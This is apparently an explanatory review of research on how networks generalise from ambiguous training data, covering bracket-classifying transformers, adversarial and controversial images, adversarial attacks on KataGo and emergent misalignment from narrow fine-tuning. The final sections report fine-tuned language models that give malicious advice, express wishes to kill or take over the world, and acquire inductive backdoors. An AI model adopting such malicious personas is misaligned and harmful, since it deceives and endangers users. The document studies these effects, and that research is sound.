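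In another maze, what an agent learned depended more on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to be following colour instead of shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They found that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel (an image's red, green or blue component), and that which channel they used was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed could change which object an agent went to.

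### Brackets that balance by count or by nesting

Video games and English sentences allow many shortcuts, so it is hard to tell which rule a network has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a task with two precisely defined rules. The network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and answers True or False. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and let n be the length of the string.

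- The **counting rule** gives True if o(n) = c(n), so the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The **nesting rule** gives True if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

The two rules disagree about the string `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule gives True. After each character from left to right, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The −1 after the third character breaks the second condition, so the nesting rule gives False.

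Every training string either satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or broke both, like `())`. The 1,000 test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested, like `())(`. A network that counts brackets should output True for all of them, and one that checks nesting should output False. Li and colleagues treated False as the correct output, so a score of 0% on the test strings means the network always followed the counting rule, and 100% means it always followed the nesting rule.

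The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used for large language models. The networks had one, two or three layers and at most about 153,000 weights. The researchers also varied two other settings. For each combination of settings they trained 15 networks, one for each pairing of five sets of starting weights with three orders of the data. All 270 scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the familiar kinds.

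On the test strings, some networks followed one of the two rules, and 18 followed neither. These 18 answered True if the string began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one. The table shows how many of the 90 networks at each depth matched each rule.

| Layers | Pure counting (0%) | Close to nesting (at least 90%) | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
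| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

The clusters are real, and Li and colleagues interpret them as evidence that a network either follows a rule or does not, but many networks behaved in ways that neither rule describes well. More than half of all the networks are missing from the table because their scores were less clear-cut. Under a looser standard, which classifies scores up to 20% as counting and scores from 80% as nesting, 53% of the networks settled on one of the two rules and kept to it for the rest of training.

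The first-symbol rule is surprising because it would score only 75% on the familiar strings. It classifies all the True strings correctly, because they must start with an opening bracket, but only half of the False ones. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the 18 networks use it only on unfamiliar strings. They suggest that the networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to use the first-symbol rule earlier in training, which supports this suggestion.

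The network's behaviour could also be described by a simpler rule, which answers True only if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening bracket. This rule is right about every training string. On the test strings, where the numbers are always equal, its answer depends only on the first symbol. The two descriptions give the same answer for every possible string, so they differ only in how the network works inside. Under either description, some networks found another rule that fitted the training data as well as the two the researchers had designed it around.

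### What decided the rule

The number of layers strongly affected which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied the most. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, also had an effect. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count, while 18 of the 30 trained without it learned the first-symbol rule. Weight decay also moved three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always favours the simplest rule. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network.

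Even when all these settings were the same, scores varied with the random starting weights and the order of the training data, which had about equally large effects. Changing just one of them often moved a network's score on the test strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. The type of network also mattered. LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, all scored above 60%, so none learned to count. The critic in the dispute about "tree" had suspected that architecture and seed both matter, and they did here, although classifying strings of brackets is very different from deciding whether a petrified trunk is a tree.

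### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's activity on familiar strings could reveal how it would treat the unfamiliar ones. They looked at its attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and takes more information from those with larger weights. They recorded these weights at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer.

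A violation is a position where the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, such as the third symbol of `())(`. Familiar strings can contain violations too, as `())` does, although both rules reject that string. In some heads, the attention weights cleanly separated the violations from the other positions. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did so on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

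Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to give the nesting rule's answer to most of the test strings. About a third of the networks that favoured nesting had no such head, so its absence was less informative. Hierarchical heads predicted which held-out networks would fall in the nesting cluster with an AUROC of 0.85.

The researchers could predict which rule a network would follow even better without looking inside it. The number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay together gave an AUROC of 0.95, but only when the researchers already had results from networks with the same settings. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings gave 0.54, barely better than guessing, while hierarchical heads still gave 0.73. Attention patterns therefore help most when nobody has tested similar networks, though they are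 far from reliable even then.

One might expect that these heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over the string, which erased the patterns. The result depended on the type of head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always give more weight to violations. In networks with these heads, erasing the patterns weakened the nesting rule.
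- **Sign-matching heads** give more weight to violations if the last position is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it is not. In networks with these heads, erasing the patterns made the answers follow the nesting rule more closely.

A sign-matching head is good evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, even though the head interferes with that rule. This may be because the head is a by-product of learning to check nesting, or because it works properly only on familiar strings.

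The researchers found this reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings, so the two classifications group the heads somewhat differently. Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, so an experiment limited to those strings would have missed most of the effect.

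### From brackets to English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Each had about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. They learned from examples such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front produces this question, because here they are the same word.

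The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary to the front gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 networks handled the familiar sentences perfectly, but on the new ones they split into two clusters, one for each rule.

In 59 of the networks, a head in the first three layers gave substantial weight to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. The reported accuracies imply that about 45 of these 59 networks (76%) mostly used the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20 (40%). The presence of such a head therefore helps predict which rule a network will use, but less well than in the bracket task. Erasing the head's pattern changed the results by less than a percentage point, so here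 it neither helped nor hindered the networks' use of the rule.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) have had more success with the parts of a model that do cause its answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits, and an unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

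The researchers first located the internal state that carries the information needed for the answer by copying activations from one input to another and checking that the answer changed as it should. For each new input, they then copied this state into the model while it processed various familiar inputs. If the model kept giving the answer it had given to the new input, it had probably used its usual method on that input, so they predicted that the answer was correct. On unfamiliar inputs, these predictions raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on activations chosen without knowing their role.

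The results are compatible because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers will be right by checking its internal state on each new input. Li and colleagues compare a network with many others to predict, before it has seen any new input, which rule it will follow. A component that interferes with a rule can help with this second kind of prediction if it tends to develop in networks that learn the rule, but it would be a poor guide for changing the network's behaviour.

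Comparing whole layers is a cruder way to make such predictions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the same 100 copies of BERT and measured how much each copy's activations on ordinary MNLI sentences differed from those of the copy that did best on the shared-words test. The more a copy's activations differed, the more its score on that test tended to differ too, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the similarity measure. But for another 100 BERT models, which varied in pre-training as well as fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24 on a test involving antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on one involving numbers. Similar activations on ordinary sentences were therefore weak evidence about how the models would handle unusual ones.

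### When the seed matters

The BERT copies differed much more on unusual sentences than on ordinary ones, and image classifiers show the same contrast. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst on the test photographs, but almost all of this difference was luck with those particular photographs. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

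From 1,000 runs on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that true accuracy on ordinary photographs varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. On a collection of sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. That is still small compared with the BERT results, perhaps because no one chose the sketches to distinguish between two particular rules.

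Different seeds produce equally accurate networks that fail on different difficult photographs. For one pair of CIFAR-10 photographs, 36% of the runs classified the first correctly and 61% the second. About 22% got both right, as expected if the two results were independent. Jordan also draws on earlier work which found that among photographs that, say, 35% of runs label as cats, about 35% really are cats. On familiar kinds of input, disagreement between seeds is therefore a good measure of how doubtful a case is.

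The seed can matter much more when a network has to apply an abstract concept to new objects. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image network pre-trained to match pictures with captions. Each training image contained two objects, which the network had to classify as the same or different.

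Across five runs, a transformer version of CLIP trained only on pairs of squiggles had median scores above 95% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but one run did much worse on all three. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained another version, with an older design, on handwritten characters, two of its five runs did much worse in the same way. All the runs of each version started from the same pre-trained weights, and the researchers state that only the order of the examples varied. Five runs are too few to tell how often this happens. The other combinations of network and training set showed no such split across all three tests.

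Tartaglini and colleagues also examined what the networks treated as "the same". In one training set, the two objects in each pair either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so a network could succeed by comparing any one of these. The researchers then tested the networks on pairs that matched in only some of these respects. The table gives the median percentage of pairs, across five runs, that the transformer classified as "same".

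| Starting point and training images | Only colour matches | Only shape matches | Colour and texture match | All three match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, coloured shapes | 86 | 15 | 96 | 97 |
| CLIP, coloured shapes | 12 | 1 | 89 | 100 |
| CLIP, plain grey shapes | 0 | 4 | 2 | 100 |

The network that started from random weights mostly compared colours. The one that started from CLIP usually needed both colour and texture to match but still largely overlooked shape. Only the network trained on grey shapes, which differ only in shape, nearly always rejected two objects with different shapes. Pre-training can therefore change which cases a concept covers, even when the later training examples are identical.

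### From small networks to large ones

Small artificial tasks let researchers train hundreds of networks and know which rules they are looking for. The experiments show that networks with near-perfect scores on ordinary tests can treat unfamiliar cases in opposite ways, and that chance alone can determine which way a network treats them. They can't show how common this is in large language models, which train on far more varied text that probably includes many examples that separate the obvious rules. The CoinRun result suggests that even a few such examples can make a big difference, but the result from the maze with the cheese shows that they sometimes don't.

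It is also unclear how the effect of the random seed changes with model size. Li and colleagues write that scale reduces random variation without eliminating it, but did not measure this themselves. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and found more variation in the larger model. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. However, the models were tested on familiar kinds of input, and Jordan attributes the variation to unstable training, which other researchers have reduced by training longer and more gently. This result is therefore weak evidence that larger models learn a wider variety of rules.

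Most of these experiments with pre-trained models repeat only the fine-tuning, because pre-training a large model many times is very expensive. Experiments on the reward models that developers use to train chatbots often do the same. Such experiments can miss differences that arise during pre-training. McCoy and colleagues, for example, started all their copies from the same BERT, and they suspected that repeating the pre-training would make the copies differ even more.

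The most important difference may be that nobody has a list of the rules that fit a large model's training data. Even in the bracket experiment, the researchers planned for two rules and found a third, because their test strings happened to distinguish it from the other two. To tell which rule a large model learned, researchers first have to find inputs on which the possible rules give different answers.

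## Inputs built to make networks disagree or fail

Ordinary test images rarely distinguish between the rules a network might have learned. If two classifiers each label 99% of a test set correctly, they can disagree on at most 2% of it, even if they rely on different features.

The best-known input built to make a network fail is the adversarial example. A researcher changes the pixels of a photograph very slightly, in whatever way most affects the network's answer, until the network gives the wrong label. People usually see no difference. They would still consider an altered photograph of an oak a central case of a tree, but the network no longer labels it as one. The boundary of a learned concept can therefore run very close to its most typical members.

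Adversarial examples are less useful for comparing two networks, because the same altered image may fool both. The researcher must also assume the correct label hasn't changed, which is safe only when the alteration is small.

### Images that two networks classify differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, avoided that assumption by setting two networks against each other, starting with networks that recognise handwritten digits. To build an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they began with random pixels and adjusted them step by step to raise the score

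c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if A is confident of a 7 and not a 3, and B is confident of the reverse. For example, if A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.10 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. They aimed for at least 0.75. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, because the two networks contradict each other and at least one must be wrong.

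The study compared nine networks. Thirty people rated 720 of the images built to make two networks disagree, along with 100 ordinary digits, for how likely each image was to contain each digit. Six of the networks were discriminative, meaning they learn only to assign labels. Images built to make two of these six disagree mostly looked meaningless to people, even though one network confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. One of the six made the same kind of error even though it had been trained on many non-digits.

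A generative classifier learns what images of each digit look like, then picks the digit that makes a new image most probable. When an image was designed to make a generative network and a discriminative one disagree, people almost always saw the digit that the generative network had picked. Across all the images, a generative network called Analysis by Synthesis predicted people's ratings best.

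A second experiment used seven networks, small photographs and 60 people. The network that best predicted people's answers was a hybrid, trained both to label images and to model what they look like. Networks with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, ranked next. In both experiments, the other participants' average ratings predicted a person's answers better than any network did.

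On ordinary digits, by contrast, discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than the generative ones did, and a discriminative network was also best on ordinary photographs. How well a network predicted people's ratings on central cases was therefore a poor guide to how well it did on the specially built images.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied the method to six networks that shared an architecture but differed in their training. People judged how different the two faces in each pair looked. Pairs built to make the networks disagree clearly showed which network was closest to people, while random pairs and systematically selected pairs did not.

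### Images that a network treats as the same

Another method is to search for inputs that a network fails to tell apart. A network is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its response. Some invariance is necessary, since a dog is still a dog when it turns round. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks are invariant to the same changes as people.

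They chose a natural image and recorded its activations, a, at one stage of a network. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels to shrink

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where a′ is the list of activations that the adjusted image produces and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. The result is a model metamer, an image that may look nothing like the original but has nearly the same activations. Later stages receive only what this stage passes on, so they match too, and the network gives both images the same label.

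About twenty people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early network stages, which closely resembled the originals. For ten standard image networks, recognition fell almost to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained without labels, and in speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

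They then showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard image network. The metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for the other networks. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one network. Its concept of a dog includes a large set of noise-like images that other networks' concepts exclude, and its performance on photographs of dogs does not reveal this.

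Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, so it seems to remove some of the peculiar invariances. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to adversarial examples did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31).

Individual people may also have peculiar invariances, but nobody can yet test this by adjusting an image against the activations of someone's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the peculiar invariances of their networks, so a recognition system need not have so many. This is a reasonable argument that such invariances are avoidable, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

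If the noise comes from peculiarities of single networks, a metamer that has to satisfy several networks at once should look more natural. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching between about four networks while adjusting each image. The method worked for convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches. Other networks recognised about 42% of the late-stage metamers, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. This supports the idea of a shared core, although the study included no trials with people. The method worked less well for transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

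### Newer networks and more natural images

Noise may be an unfair test, because a classifier learns to tell objects from one another, not from noise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two of them transformers. They built 1,008 pictures on which two networks disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. All the pictures contained object-like shapes. For each picture, ten people chose between the two labels.

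Each network matched people's choices on the pictures that targeted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Every choice had to match exactly one of the two networks, so the average over all four was bound to be about 50%. Only the differences between networks are informative, and these were small. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network with humanlike concepts would have scored about 86%, and the networks compared with it would have scored correspondingly less.

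Networks that the search had not targeted provide a fairer comparison. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 of them, all adversarially trained:

| Comparison on the 1,008 pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A network and a person | 67.3% |
| Two networks | 67.2% |

The search did not target these networks or the participants, so quirks that only a targeted search would expose can't explain the gap. The networks differed from one another about as much as they differed from people. Neither size, ordinary accuracy nor resistance to adversarial examples predicted which networks agreed most with people. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each network, so they could not separate the effect of its design from that of its random seed.

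It is also unclear whether generative training would close the gap in larger networks. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares 25 generative models with people on pictures containing deliberate errors. Models more sensitive to wrong shadows also matched people's ratings of those pictures better (correlation 0.81), but there was almost no such relationship for wrong light direction (0.05).

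### A blind spot in Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Good players can tell well in advance which groups are safe. The rules determine what can be captured, so a program that misjudges a group is wrong, even if the position is unusual.

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human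 players, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help, winning even after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones, a very large head start.

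According to a comment under the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo makes this error only when the surrounding group links back to itself. The commenter suspects the cause is KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A local rule for judging whether a group is safe could work on almost every group but fail on one that forms a closed loop.

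KataGo's developer set 0.08% of practice games to start from ring positions, and the original attacker then won none of 50 games against the retrained network at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer observed that the network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, which left it vulnerable to an attacker that settled the outcome earlier.

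In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. For the other, they built a Go program around a transformer. The table shows how often newly trained ring attackers won.

| Defending network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
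|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different attacker, so the figures don't measure steady progress or decline. The rings varied in size and in the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to deal with one could still lose to the next. The transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs significantly reduced the original attack's success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that this network remained vulnerable.

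The researchers suspect that self-play explains why KataGo misjudges rings of stones. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom see a ring in danger, so a rule that misjudges rings does little harm to its results in training. KataGo's strength is therefore good evidence of how well it handles the positions that strong play produces, but very weak evidence of how it handles positions that such play avoids.

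Unlike the noise-like metamers, this fault is common to many networks. People have used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs, so two such programs could agree that a doomed ring was safe. The details differ between programs, since the attacker trained against KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two others without further training.

Another commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* saw the failure as evidence against natural abstractions, but thought its seriousness depended on whether KataGo's concepts had one or two faults or many. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest there are more than one or two. They also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits. Still, the defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the network from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits,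 but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

KataGo remains far ahead of humans in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (quoted by Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke made this claim on a livestream and reported no experiment, but it fits the earlier results.

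### How much built inputs say about ordinary ones

A determined search can find errors so rare that no user would encounter them. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* describes inputs built to make models disagree as a "magnifying glass" for differences between models, and treats the scores as relative, not absolute, measures of model quality. By the same reasoning, the 50% in Reznik and colleagues' experiment is not an error rate for photographs. The network rankings reversed in Golan and colleagues' experiments, so someone who cares only about ordinary digits could choose the wrong network by relying on digits constructed to make networks disagree.

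Golan and colleagues reply that natural images are necessary but insufficient, because a flexible network can match people's labels on familiar images while using different features. This is a good argument about which concept the network learned, but it doesn't show how often the difference matters in use, which depends on where the inputs come from. Random photographs will seldom expose a rare flaw, but an opponent will search for one, as will a system optimising its output against a reward model. The Go attack required only legal moves that a person could learn.

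Finding inputs that make networks fail doesn't always require a search. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, recognise that a picture and its rotated or rescaled copy show the same thing. The paper uses pictures ranging from sparse sketches to photographs and abstract art, and describes this ability as fragile. People often rotate and resize pictures, so such failures could easily appear in ordinary use.

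## Fine-tuning large language models on narrow examples

A researcher who fine-tunes a large language model knows what the new examples have in common, even though nobody could list all the rules that fit the model's original training text. Suppose the examples are all answers to programming requests, and every answer contains insecure code. They fit the narrow concept "write insecure code", but also broader ones such as "harm the user without saying so" and "answer as a malicious person would". All three concepts predict the same answers to programming requests, so the researcher asks the fine-tuned model about something else, such as what to do when bored, to tell which one it learned. Small networks trained from scratch on ambiguous data have to build whatever rule they use, whereas a large model has already processed many texts about malicious people before fine-tuning begins.

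### Insecure code and malicious answers

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and some of them expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. The researchers called this result emergent misalignment.

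According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two control datasets did not produce the effect: secure code, and insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The model learned to write insecure code from the educational dataset too, so this alone can't explain the malicious answers. The two insecure-code datasets differed in whether the user wanted the flaw, which suggests that the model had learned something closer to "harm an unsuspecting user". Of the models in the study, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, showed the effect most strongly.

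Even so, most answers remained harmless. The best-known rate of harmful answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds per dataset. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct advice did. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

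Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only scores for its own answers and no examples of bad answers written by others. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suspect that training drew on something the model already represented.

### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples with no harmful content, going through the set three times. Each example paired a request to name a bird species with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used.

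The training examples fit at least three concepts, which are old names for birds, old-fashioned vocabulary in general, and life in the nineteenth century. When asked how many states the US has, the fine-tuned model answered 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Neither answer concerns vocabulary, so the model had learned the broadest of the three concepts, at least for some questions. Selected experiments from the study also worked on several open models.

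Other datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave pro-Israel answers to political questions. In this model, sparse autoencoder features related to Israel in general became more active, but features for Israeli food did not.

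In the bird experiment, some models trained on modern bird names also gave nineteenth-century answers, which remains unexplained. Part of the shift may therefore come from something other than the age of the names, perhaps the bare style of the answers. A fair estimate of the old names' effect therefore requires subtracting the effect of the modern ones.

Such side effects are hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and found 6,575 of them for eight target behaviours. They then asked machine learning researchers which behaviour each of a sample of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. The search favoured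 datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people might do better on a typical dataset. The language model's accuracy shows that the examples did contain clues to how the trained model would generalise from them, though people mostly missed these clues.

### Variation between models and seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether large models all generalise from the same examples in the same way, which would let a developer test one model and trust the result for the rest. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using two seeds for each open model. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another language model scored each completion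 from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

The effect appeared in GPT-4o. It was statistically significant on both seeds in two of the open models and on only one seed in three others. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
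|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The sizes of the differences show how much the seed matters better than the number of significant results does, since Llama's 0.99 is almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02 but only the second passed the threshold. Llama's difference doubled from one seed to the other, and DeepSeek-V3.1's grew by 1.36 points, more than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. The effect varied more between models than between seeds, and it tended to be stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67). Yet when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned on the same test, so a model that doesn't become misaligned after training on one dataset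 may still do so after training on another.

The seed also affected whether some models learned the narrow task before their behaviour changed more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and examined the last one from before the model became significantly less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. By that point, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had fully learned to write insecure code with one seed, but had learned only 6% of the task with the other. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% with one seed and nothing with the other. Two seeds are too few to show how often the narrow task is learned first.

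Other evidence suggests that the fine-tuning seed usually changes the strength of an effect but not its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five copies of each model, fine-tuned on the same data with only the seed changed. Every copy became more harmful than the original model. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model, the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

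The pre-training seed may matter much more than the fine-tuning seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pre-training seed and finished pre-training with losses within 5% of one another. The researchers fine-tuned them all on the same task. How well the models generalised beyond the fine-tuning examples varied more than sevenfold, although those that failed to generalise fitted the examples just as well as those that succeeded. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different seeds each, the results varied much only for models near the line between success and failure. This supports the suspicion of McCoy and colleagues that repeating only the fine-tuning hides much of the variation. But pre-training 278 models is affordable only if they are far smaller than a commercial chatbot,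 so the sevenfold figure may not apply to larger models.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on when pre-training stops. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of the open model OLMo3 saved at successive points in its pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pre-training went on. The results were averages over four seeds, and the model's scores on common tests were stable throughout.

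### A shared line between familiar and unfamiliar topics

Some of the variation between models has a simple pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one topic and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. If p_in is the rate on the training topic and p_out the rate on another topic, the results roughly follow

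Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of topics. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then do so for 16% of questions about home repairs, and a model at 84% would do so for 31%.

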